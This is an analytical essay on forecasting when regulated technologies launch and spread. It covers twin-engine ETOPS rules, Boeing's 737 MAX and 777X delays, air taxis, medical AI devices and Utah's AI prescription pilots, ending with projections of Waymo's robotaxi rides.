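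Twin-engine ETOPS flights then grew at least thirtyfold, from under 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, or about 20% a year. During the 1990s the twin-engine Boeing 767 became the most common airliner between North America and Europe. A forecaster who extrapolated from the number of twins crossing the Atlantic before 1985 would have missed this growth, but one who watched the engine shutdown rate had good reason to expect that longer diversions would be allowed.

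The direction of change was easier to predict than the dates. In 1985 the FAA allowed a 15% extension of the 120-minute limit, to 138 minutes. It removed the extension in 1988 and restored it in 1994, though engines had not become worse and then better in between. Regulators also disagreed about the same aircraft. Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval on the day of its first delivery in 1995, and the FAA accepted extra design work and testing in place of service experience. European regulators objected, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Old Faithful* reports that they held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year.

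The shutdown rate also doesn't account for a single cause stopping both engines. Better engines would not have prevented two cases the FAA cites, in which twin-engine planes landed without any engine power. One ran out of fuel in 1983 because crews had loaded too little, and the other did in 2001 because of a leak that the pilots hadn't noticed.

Such a threshold is also less reliable for small fleets. An airline with 100 twins flying ten hours a day collects 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten twins flying the same hours exceeds that rate after one shutdown and stays above it for a year. The FAA says it will not withdraw approval for a high rate alone. Forecasters should likewise not rely on one year's figures alone to predict a small operator's status.

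### The return of the 737 MAX

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of that software as major rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. That classification allowed the system to depend on one sensor. The one-in-a-billion standard was in force throughout, but Boeing had not applied it to this failure. In 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to press manufacturers to document how quickly pilots respond to failures, and the 2024 guidance includes that instruction.

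Boeing's public estimates of when the FAA would lift the ban moved repeatedly. The agency lifted it on 18 November 2020.

| When Boeing gave the estimate | Expected approval | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Early in the fourth quarter of 2019 | About 3 months | 16 months |
| November 2019 | Mid-December 2019 | 1 month | 12 months |
| January 2020 | Mid-2020 | About 5 months | 10 months |
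| April 2020 | In time for deliveries in the third quarter | 2 to 5 months | 7 months |
| July 2020 | In time for deliveries in the fourth quarter | 2 to 5 months | 4 months |

Between July 2019 and July 2020, the expected date slipped by about a year, and only the last estimate was right. In December 2019 the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing that its schedule was not realistic, so the regulator was the better forecaster.

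In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a computer fault could push the nose down so fast that some pilots might not recover in time, and Boeing redesigned the system so that two flight computers check each other. In early 2020 Boeing had to fix more software faults and wiring that did not meet the rules. The pandemic then slowed the work and made the planes less urgent for airlines.

Approval also came country by country. Europe followed the FAA in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not fly the MAX with passengers again until January 2023. But once the FAA had approved the plane's return, Boeing could deliver from a stock of about 450 finished aircraft. Supply as well as demand had built up during the wait, so growth after launch could start faster than an ordinary Bass curve allows.

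### The 777X

When Boeing launched the 777X in 2013, it promised the first delivery in 2020. The first version, the 777-9, flew in January 2020, and no airline has received one yet.

| When Boeing gave the date | First delivery expected in | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 2020 | 6.6 |
| October 2019 | Early 2021 | 1.3 |
| July 2020 | 2022 | 1.9 |
| January 2021 | Late 2023 | 2.8 |
| April 2022 | 2025 | 3.2 |
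| October 2024 | 2026 | 1.7 |
| October 2025 | 2027 | 1.7 |

Where Boeing named only a year, the last column counts to the middle of that year. Between October 2019 and October 2025, the expected delivery date slipped by about six years, so by its own estimate Boeing was no closer to delivery at the end of that period than at the start. The dates McKinsey's experts forecast for private self-driving cars slipped in a similar way.

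Engine problems explain only part of the seven-year delay. Gracias (2026), in *Largest Commercial Jet Engine On Earth Also Has Large And Unique Problems*, blames the engine, including cracks in its seals and in the thrust links that connect it to the aircraft. But Boeing had already moved the date from 2020 to 2025 when it found the cracked thrust links in August 2024. Earlier causes included a durability problem in the engine, a cargo door that failed in a 2019 strength test, and a December 2020 test flight in which the nose pitched without a command.

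The 777X's delivery date is in doubt again. In June 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that the timing of ETOPS tests was unknown but would not affect deliveries, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*. In September he announced further delays, which the German article *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* attributes to the engine's pending approval. That month its maker, GE Aerospace, was confident that the engine's seal problem would not delay entry into service in 2027, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* was describing another delay to certification.

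Lufthansa now expects its first 777-9 in the second quarter of 2027, so it is keeping its old A340s flying until that summer, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*. Emirates expects its first only at the end of that year. Aviation Week's *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s* reports that the airline has also said it will refuse the first ten aircraft built for it, while Boeing prepares to modify its early 777-9s. A stock of finished aircraft sped up the MAX's launch, but it does not always do so, because the aircraft need rework if the design changes during the wait.

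### Air taxis

Electric air taxis are aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers across a city. Several companies developing them went public in 2021, promising service within about three years.

| Company | Forecast | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joby (US) | Passenger service in 2024 | No FAA type certificate |
| Archer (US) | Passenger service in 2024 | No FAA type certificate |
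| Lilium (Germany) | Passenger service in 2024 | Insolvent twice, operations closed |
| Volocopter (Germany) | Flights at the 2024 Paris Olympics | No paid service, insolvent, then sold |
| Vertical Aerospace (UK) | Certification in 2024 | Aiming for 2028 |

All five missed, though like the car executives' predictions, these forecasts were not independent.

The companies' order books did not predict the delays. Vertical announced about 1,500 provisional orders and Eve, a Brazilian company, nearly 3,000, though Eve did not fly a full-size prototype until December 2025. Joby planned to run its own service and had few orders, yet it was the furthest along with the FAA. An airline could usually cancel a provisional order cheaply, so signing one committed it to very little. Orders can help forecast demand if an aircraft arrives, but they are almost no help in forecasting when it will arrive.

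ETOPS was easier to forecast because twin-engine airliners were already flying millions of hours a year, and everyone could see how often their engines failed. An air taxi can't carry paying passengers in the United States until it has a certificate, so it can't build up that kind of record in passenger service first. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that Europe's regulator plans to hold air taxis over congested areas to the airliners' standard of one in a billion. A few thousand prototype flights provide very little evidence of whether an air taxi meets that standard.

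The launch date also depends on which country's regulator is deciding. China certified EHang's pilotless two-seat air taxi in October 2023 and gave the first operators permission to fly paying passengers in March 2025. EHang's design is simpler and flies short trips. A forecast that covered only American and European companies would have missed the first launch.

### Is the slippage regular enough to use?

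A simple way to forecast a launch date is to take the company's promised date and add the usual delay. The list below gives eight airliners and the delivery date their makers promised when they launched each program.

| Aircraft | Launched | Promised | First delivery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 1990 | 1995 | May 1995 | None |
| Airbus A380 | 2000 | 2006 | October 2007 | About 1.5 years |
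| Boeing 787 | 2004 | 2008 | September 2011 | Over 3 years |
| Airbus A350 | 2006 | Mid-2013 | December 2014 | 1.5 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | 2011 | 2017 | May 2017 | None |
| Boeing 777-9 | 2013 | 2020 | 2027 at the earliest | About 7 years or more |
| Boeing 737-10 | 2017 | 2020 | Certified October 2026 | About 6 years |
| Airbus A321XLR | 2019 | 2023 | October 2024 | About 1 year |

The median delay is about a year and a half and the average is about two and a half years, but neither is a good correction to the promised date for a single aircraft. Adding 18 months would have been nearly right for the three Airbus aircraft but wrong by more than four years for the two latest Boeings. Eight well-known programmes are too few to separate the effect of the manufacturer from the effects of the period, the aircraft's size and how much of it was new.

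The table also includes only programmes that succeeded. Mitsubishi launched a regional jet in 2008, promised it for 2013, postponed it six times and cancelled it in 2023. With it included, one programme in nine failed after launch, and the average delay is undefined because that jet never arrived. A forecaster would do better to use the table as a rough distribution, with a fair chance of arrival on time, a long tail of delays and some chance of cancellation.

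Delays seem more regular once a programme is late. For long periods, the expected dates for the 777X and the grounded MAX each moved back by about a year for every year that passed. This fits a constant hazard, in which the chance of approval in any given month stays the same however long the wait has been. Two cases, both from Boeing, are weak evidence for a rule, but they suggest ignoring each new date until the programme passes another step.

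Forecasts made near the end of certification are much better. In mid-September 2026, Ortberg said the 737-10 should have its certificate "very soon" (Vasile 2026, *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming 'Very Soon,' Boeing CEO Says*), and it came in October. By then Boeing had finished most of the proof. Ortberg was less reliable on the 777X, whose engine still lacked approval. The remaining steps are a better guide than the speaker's record, much as a drug's trial phase is a better guide than its company's optimism.

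### Do regulators cause the delay?

The problems found in these programmes suggest that faults in the aircraft mainly caused the delays, though makers and their supporters often blame slow officials. The 777X needed new thrust links. The 737-7 and 737-10 waited on a fix for an anti-icing system that could overheat and damage the engine housing. Boeing asked for an exemption that would have let the 737-7 fly before it had a fix, then withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. In each case, approval on the original date would have put aircraft with a known or undiscovered fault into service.

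The MAX 8 shows that an on-time approval may not last. The aircraft reached its first airline on schedule in 2017, but the FAA grounded it less than two years later. After the crashes, the FAA checked more of Boeing's work itself, and Congress tightened the law. Some of the later delay therefore came from a stricter examination, which found faults that a looser one might have passed. The delay depended on both the aircraft's faults and how closely officials looked for them.

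Regulators caused some of the delay themselves. Air taxis fitted neither the rules for aeroplanes nor those for helicopters. The FAA changed its approach to certifying them in 2022 and published final requirements for Joby's aircraft in March 2024, 16 months after proposing them. Joby had planned to start service that year, and could not have done so even with a perfect aircraft. But at the end of 2025 Joby was still running ground tests on the first aircraft it had built for FAA pilots to fly, so the rules were no longer what was delaying it.

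### Software that learns

Both ways of proving an aircraft's safety become harder if a neural network does part of the flying. Much of the network's behaviour comes from training data instead of code that an engineer wrote to meet a requirement. Development assurance traces each requirement to the part that meets it, and a neural network may have no such part.

Redundancy also helps less with neural networks. Two copies of the same network will make the same mistake about an unusual cloud, so the one-in-a-billion calculation for two independent computers does not apply. Makers could use networks trained separately on different data, although these may still fail in the same situations. They could also pair the network with simple conventional software that takes over when the aircraft leaves safe limits. This is easier to certify because the proof can rest on the conventional software, but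 it works only where engineers can define the safe limits in advance.

Removing the pilot raises the requirements for everything else on board. The FAA lets manufacturers count on the crew to handle a failure if the crew can reasonably be expected to do so. A failure that counts as major because a pilot can recover from it might be catastrophic without one, and the permitted rate would then drop from one in 100,000 flight hours to one in a billion. Either the equipment would have to be 10,000 times as reliable, or the software would have to do the pilot's part to a provable standard. Manufacturers can't simply show that the software errs less often than pilots, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors.

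Regulators have started with the easier cases. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and recommends beginning with uses where failure does little harm. The European regulator's 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. It applies to software that assists people or works alongside them, but not to systems that act without a human.

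A frozen model can still change through updates. The FAA expects the maker to at least reassess the safety analysis for any modification. That reassessment may lead to a short statement or a whole new plan. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, but an aircraft maker that retrained its network every month would have to reassess the safety analysis each time.

A forecast for pilotless airliners therefore has to allow time for regulators to complete the rules, because the engineering can't be finished until those rules define success. The air taxis' experience suggests that this step can take more than a year after regulators publish a proposal. Until the rules are complete, the most informative events to watch are approvals in the low-harm categories, especially any that let a learning system build up a failure record like the one that engines provided for ETOPS.

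## How fast is medical AI adopted once it is approved?

In a threshold model, the adoption curve starts on the launch date. That was a fair assumption for the 737 MAX, because Boeing already had finished aircraft waiting for the FAA's approval. Medical AI is a harder test of that assumption. The FDA has authorised well over a thousand AI products, some of them many years ago, and insurance records show how often doctors bill for using them.

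### Many approvals, few patients

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the previous count, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them uses generative AI. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA warns the list is incomplete, because staff compile it by looking for AI terms in public summaries. About three quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology.

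For most of these products, the approval standard was fairly low. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's list in July 2025 had come through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The title of a 2026 paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, suggests that the FDA's count is a poor measure of benefit to patients.

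Researchers measure use through billing codes, the standard codes that American doctors put on insurance claims. One early attempt was Wu and colleagues' *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*. An earlier version searched 16 billion claims from 2015 to mid-2023 and found that only 16 AI procedures had their own codes, although the FDA had authorised over 500 AI devices by then. Four of the 16 had more than 1,000 claims, and two had none. An AI test for coronary artery disease had 67,306 claims, and AI tests for diabetic eye disease had 15,097.

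Most of those codes were only about a year old, so low numbers were to be expected. Later studies found fast growth from a tiny base. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted 335 uses of AI software among privately insured adults in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023, growth of about 83% a year. Over the six years, 8,272 of roughly 16 million patients had such a service, or about one in 1,900. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that AI service claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023, roughly doubling every year.

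An exponential curve fits both series well, but each depends on very few products. The coronary test accounts for three quarters of the uses that Zhang and colleagues counted. In the Medicare data, almost 40,000 of the 104,769 people who received AI-enabled care in 2023 had the same heart test, probably because the Mayo Clinic was running a trial of it. Minnesota, where the clinic is based, had nearly 13,000 recipients per million Medicare members, compared with 136 in Vermont. Growth from that test could stop when the trial ends.

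Claims also miss a lot of use. A hospital that buys scan-sorting software out of its own budget may never bill anyone for it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their count leaves out AI built into scanners or installed on hospitals' own systems. Actual use is therefore higher than claims show, probably much higher in radiology. Claims are a better guide for products that clinics can't easily afford unless an insurer pays for each use.

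### An eye test without an eye doctor

The best-documented product of that kind is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The disease often has no early symptoms, so doctors recommend that people with diabetes get an eye exam every year, but many don't. With IDx-DR, a nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic can photograph the eyes and get an answer during the same visit, without a specialist looking at the pictures.

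Unlike driverless cars, the test had to meet a written capability threshold. The company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Existing staff photographed their eyes after about four hours of training. Expert photographers took separate, better photographs of the same eyes, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers compared the test's results with the centre's grades for the 819 people who had both.

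| Measure | Target fixed in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients the test caught) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of the others it cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Share of patients whose photographs it could read | None listed | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The company had discussed the first two targets with the FDA beforehand. The sensitivity result passed narrowly, and its confidence interval includes values below the target. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, so a forecaster who relied on that figure would have expected the system to pass easily. In the trial, the system referred 238 people to an eye specialist, of whom 65 did not need to go, and it cleared 25 people who did have the disease. That compares well with ophthalmologists, who caught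 between 33% and 73% of cases by looking into the eye in earlier studies that used the same grading standard.

The FDA announced the authorisation on 11 April 2018. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the software works with one model of camera and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells them to come back in 12 months. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking it. April 2018 was the launch date by the definitions used for driverless cars.

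### Payment, liability and room in the clinic's day

Clinics had no billing code for the test until January 2021, 33 months after the authorisation. Even then Medicare had no national price, and each regional contractor set its own. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* reported that the contractors for Florida and for a group of 11 states agreed to pay $54.51. The contractor for Kentucky and Ohio rejected the Academy's recommended price. Medicare finalised a national payment in its fee schedule for 2022, nearly four years after the FDA's decision. By 2023 the payment was $45.75.

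In *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023) followed four health systems for a year after they installed the test. Their combined use rose from 89 exams a month to 174. If Medicare's 2023 rate applied to every exam, 174 a month would bring in about $96,000 a year, or only $24,000 for each health system to cover the camera, software and staff time. The coronary test earned about $930 per use in a doctor's office in 2021, around twenty times as much per use. It had also had a billing code for three years longer, so price can't explain all of its lead in adoption.

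Liability was the second extra condition. A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the software's mistakes, and may worry about being sued if the software misses a case. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, dealt with this by accepting liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional, so a forecaster should not assume the next company will offer it.

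The hardest condition to meet was fitting the test into the clinic's day. In the trial, more than a third of patients needed at least one repeat set of photographs, and almost a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils. Each delay is small, but a busy clinic faces them dozens of times a month. Photographs can also be worse in daily practice. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, at Temple University, pictures taken in primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics. Stanford's health system needed about a year to get the test through its security and computer departments, according to Harvard Public Health.

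Goldstein and colleagues say successful adoption needed champions among managers and doctors, staff and resources set aside for the project, and a workflow that covers the time before, during and after the visit. They give before-and-after figures only for the "clinical champion", a doctor who takes charge of the project. One health system went from eight exams a month to 95 three months after finding one. Another went from 16 to 79. All four researchers worked for the software's maker, which had picked the sites, and there was no comparison group. The 95 and the 79 also add up to the 174 that all four systems reported at the end of the year, so either some of the gains faded or the other two systems were doing almost no exams. But the software was the same before and after the champion arrived, so something other than its accuracy was limiting its use.

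Use of AI to detect diabetic retinopathy barely changed nationally between 2021 and 2023. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) summarises a Stanford-led study of almost five million patients with diabetes at 62 American healthcare organisations. Staff billed for the AI test 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023. Over the same period, use of older remote tests, in which a person elsewhere reads a photograph of the eye, nearly tripled. The clinics were therefore willing to screen more people, but chose to do it with human readers.

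In the insurance claims that Wu and colleagues examined, use of the AI test grew exponentially over roughly the same period. The Stanford-led study covers a particular group of organisations, so the growth may have come from clinics outside it, and neither dataset represents the whole country. The maker now reports having installed the test in more than 1,000 clinics, but Goldstein and colleagues' figures show that a clinic can own the test and use it only twice a week.

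Prospects for adoption may have improved since 2023. The FDA has authorised competing tests, and one now runs inside the widely used Epic medical records system, so a doctor can order the exam and see the result without leaving the patient's record (Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*). There is also more evidence that the test helps patients. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes an exploratory study of whether referrals from such a test lead more patients to have their yearly eye exam, and reports smaller disparities for African American adults.

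### When better AI meets more resistance

One obstacle could grow as the technology improves, whereas a forecaster might expect those described so far to shrink. The Australian economists Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik described it in November 2026 in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*. They model doctors who are paid for each scan they interpret and write a report on, and who have some influence over what insurers cover.

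Let q be how capable the AI is. At first it helps with parts of the job, such as measuring a tumour, and the doctors keep the savings, B(q), because they still write the report and collect the fee. A more capable AI can do the whole reading by itself, which removes x(q) paid reviews per case. If θ is the doctors' profit on a review, their gain from switching a case to AI is

s(q) = B(q) − θ·x(q)

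Doctors favour AI when s is positive and oppose it when s is negative. Their gain grows as long as each improvement in AI saves them more than they lose in profit from displaced reviews, and then it falls. It ends up negative if the total profit on the reviews that AI can eventually displace exceeds the total savings it can eventually bring.

Fooken and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. In dollars, a doctor earns a $100 fee for each review and spends $50 worth of time on it, leaving $50 of profit. AI assistance saves $25 on each report it can help with. The AI can assist with harder reports than it can review without the doctor, so replacement lags behind assistance.

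| Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can do alone | Doctors' gain per case |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | +$3 |
| 42% | 12% | +$5 |
| 75% | 38% | $0 |
| 84% | 50% | −$4 |
| 98% | 84% | −$18 |

Doctors start to oppose AI when it can handle 38% of reports without them. The insurer or official who decides on coverage then weighs their loss against the benefit to patients. Let U(a, q) be the value to patients when a share a of cases uses AI, and λ the weight that the decision-maker gives to a dollar of patient value compared with a dollar of doctors' income. Adoption stops expanding when the value to patients of one more case, Uₐ, satisfies

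Uₐ = −s(q)/λ

With λ = 0.75, as in the example, patients in the last row of the table go without AI in cases where it would be worth up to $23.50 to them. This forgone value at the margin is the *adoption gap*. Once doctors oppose AI, each improvement to it costs them more and widens the gap.

Adoption does not have to fall when the gap widens, because better AI is also more valuable to patients. In the example, though, the share of cases that use AI falls for a while as AI improves, from about 48% to 39%, while the share that would be best for patients rises from 46% to 54%. A smooth curve fitted to the early years would get the direction of adoption wrong.

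The decision-maker can also keep doctors' support by requiring them to review AI results more often than patients would choose to pay for. In the example, this adds a paid review in one case out of six, and doctors' opposition becomes strong enough to hold adoption back only once AI can do about half of the reports alone.

This is a theory, and its numbers don't come from data. It assumes that fees stay fixed as AI improves and that everyone knows how good the AI is. The gap can narrow instead if better AI becomes useful for complicated cases quickly enough, because AI is less able to replace doctors in those cases. The results also depend on the assumption that doctors who lose reviews keep the savings. If hospitals take the savings from cases that AI handles alone, opposition starts much earlier. If doctors earn a salary or a fixed amount per case, the reason for opposition disappears,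 and they may prefer fewer reviews than patients need.

Forecasters can check that last result. Danish researchers have used past scans from public hospitals, where doctors are on salaries, to test AI that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. If the theory is right, an equally good system should meet less resistance in those hospitals than in American hospitals where radiologists bill per scan.

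Low payment and busy clinics explain the eye test's slow start better than opposition from specialists does. The test's most likely users are people who would otherwise have had no exam, so it takes little income from eye doctors and probably sends them new patients. The American Academy of Ophthalmology complained that Medicare's contractors were paying too little for it.

### Radiologists ten years after the prediction

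In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image reading.

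Hinton forecast AI's capability, not whether the other conditions for adoption would be met. Radiology has had far more AI authorisations than any other specialty, but Medicare still ties payment to a professional's interpretation and written report. A department that let software read a scan alone would lose that fee unless a new one replaced it. In 2020 the two main American radiology organisations told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation, including software that only identifies normal scans.

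Fooken and colleagues avoid attributing motives, and the organisations themselves said their concern was that performance varied between hospitals. Epic's sepsis tool failed in real hospitals, which suggests that this concern was fair. It is hard to separate this explanation from one based on income, because both predict the same behaviour. It is also unclear how far the capability condition has been met, since outperforming radiologists on a test set is easier than reading every scan that arrives at any hospital without a human check.

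An earlier kind of radiology software shows that payment can increase adoption even when the benefit is doubtful. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. Its use spread after Medicare started paying for it in 2001, although large studies later found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. For forecasting its adoption in 2000, Medicare's fee schedule would have been more useful than published research.

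### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can take over a part of medicine that the law reserves for doctors and other licensed staff. On 6 January 2026 the state and the company Doctronic agreed that Doctronic's AI could renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and Utah has agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as it keeps to the contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)).

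Utah is approving AI prescription renewals in stages, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians check the AI's decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. The AI must pass complicated cases to a clinician.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

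If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of such errors is below 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the limit is 0.6%. For Doctronic, 1,250 patients without one would bring it to 0.24%. Those limits may be good enough for acne cream, but they would be much too loose for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, so clean results here would not by themselves justify a wider list of drugs.

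The weekly sample is meant to catch later problems, such as an update that makes the software worse. How well it works depends on its size. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, the sample would include at least one error in about two weeks out of three if 5% of prescriptions were wrong, but in only one week in ten if 0.5% were.

Nolla's pilot is only two months old, so it is too early to judge. Doctronic's first results came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with its recommendation 91% of the time. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The 91% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians would agree. A disagreement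 is dangerous only if the AI renewed a drug it should have stopped, since a patient who is wrongly refused only has to visit a doctor.

After five months the pilot was still in its first stage. Each stage ends when enough patients have used the service, so slow uptake also delays permission for the next stage. The ETOPS rules also made permission depend on use, but airlines could collect the evidence on other routes.

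Even after one part of a government approves a medical AI, another part can object. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and demanded that the state stop the pilot immediately. State officials kept it running, according to Medical Economics (2026). In May the state's AI office considered whether to require that the AI see each patient's existing medical records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Pharmacists have also objected. One told Drug Topics (2026) that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing a blood pressure drug, which Doctronic's AI cannot do. If pharmacists were reluctant to fill the AI's prescriptions, the pilot could fail even if it kept its approval.

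### When something else is the binding condition

The eye test gives a rough check on how much error the choice of launch date can cause. A forecaster in 2018 who started the average Bass curve at the FDA's authorisation would have predicted that the test would reach 41% of the market by the end of 2023. Starting the curve at the billing code gives 15%, and starting it at the national price gives about 9%. If the market is only the patients who miss their yearly eye exam, who are a third or more of the total, then the AI test reached fewer than 0.2% of them in 2023 in the organisations that the Stanford-led study covered.

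Correcting the date removes most of the error in percentage points, but the forecast is still about 50 times too high because the extra conditions are of two types. Medicare sets one national price on a known date, so a threshold model can treat payment as another gate. But each clinic decides separately whether to find a champion, connect the software to its records and rearrange its appointments. Those decisions make adoption rise slowly and smoothly after launch, so a forecaster should represent them with a lower p or a smaller market than for an average product.

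Chatbots faced none of this, because the person who decided to use one also got the benefit and paid little or nothing. In American medicine, the patient benefits, an insurer pays and a clinic does the work. A third condition, beyond capability and approval, is most likely to limit adoption when these roles fall to different parties and at least one of them loses money or time from the change.

The first two conditions can still hold back adoption elsewhere in medicine. No device on the FDA's list runs on a large language model, and in 2026 the FDA was still asking the public how it should assess generative AI devices. Approval is therefore still an obstacle for a chatbot that diagnoses patients without a doctor, and a forecaster would learn a lot from a first authorisation. Several products for diabetic eye tests already have permission, so a forecaster would learn little from another authorisation.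 The more useful figures there are the Medicare price and the number of exams per clinic.

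## How would one forecast the driverless share of ride-hailing in 2030?

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some American cities and are still illegal in others, so a forecast of their national share in 2030 can start from either kind of model. Nobody can score that forecast for another four years, but each model also implies figures for 2026 and 2027, which can be checked sooner.

Ride-hailing means trips that people book through an app such as Uber's, Lyft's or Waymo's. *Google’s Waymo seen capturing 10% of U.S. rideshare trips by 2030* (2025) reports that analysts at the bank Wells Fargo expected Waymo to give 465 million rides in 2030, or 10% of the U.S. total. That implies a market of 4.65 billion trips a year, or about 89 million a week. The calculations below use this as the 2030 market size.

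### Extending Waymo's rides

Waymo and its parent Alphabet have announced these figures for paid rides.

| When | Rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| October 2024 | over 150,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "more than half a million" |

The February figure comes from *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), and the November figure comes from *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that Waymo had passed 500,000 and had doubled its rides in less than a year (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai, 2026).

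Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, doubling every 6.6 months on average, but they doubled only once in the last 11 of those months. Extending the faster rate gives about 1.3 million rides a week by the end of 2026, and extending the slower one gives about 0.9 million. Waymo's target was one million.

The two trends' projections for September, about 890,000 and 710,000 rides a week, both look too high. "More than half a million" could mean almost anything up to a million, but California's regulator publishes ride counts that narrow it down. Hubbard puts Waymo's California rides at about 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above the April peak of 330,400. California had about two thirds of Waymo's rides in spring, and if that share hadn't changed, the national total in September was about 540,000 a week. California also had roughly 55% of the fleet that Herger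 (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, lists by city. If cars elsewhere were as busy as California's, the national total was about 650,000.

One reason for the shortfall is that Waymo's freeway driving was suspended in May over construction zones. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose by about a quarter in September as freeway service gradually returned. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways again, and the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets. A smooth curve fitted to rides up to March could not have accounted for either suspension.

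### Carrying the curves to 2030

A Waymo car now gives about 150 rides a week (roughly 600,000 rides from 4,000 cars), so we can convert projected rides into a fleet size. The table extends both trends to the middle of 2030 and adds a third based on California, where September's rides were 50% higher than a year earlier. The third trend applies that growth rate, a doubling every 20.5 months, to 600,000 national rides a week in September 2026.

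| Growth measured over | Doubling time | Rides per week, mid-2030 | Share of 89 million | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.6 months | 106 million | 119% | 710,000 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 11 months | 12.4 million | 14% | 83,000 |
| September 2025 to September 2026, California | 20.5 months | 2.8 million | 3% | 19,000 |

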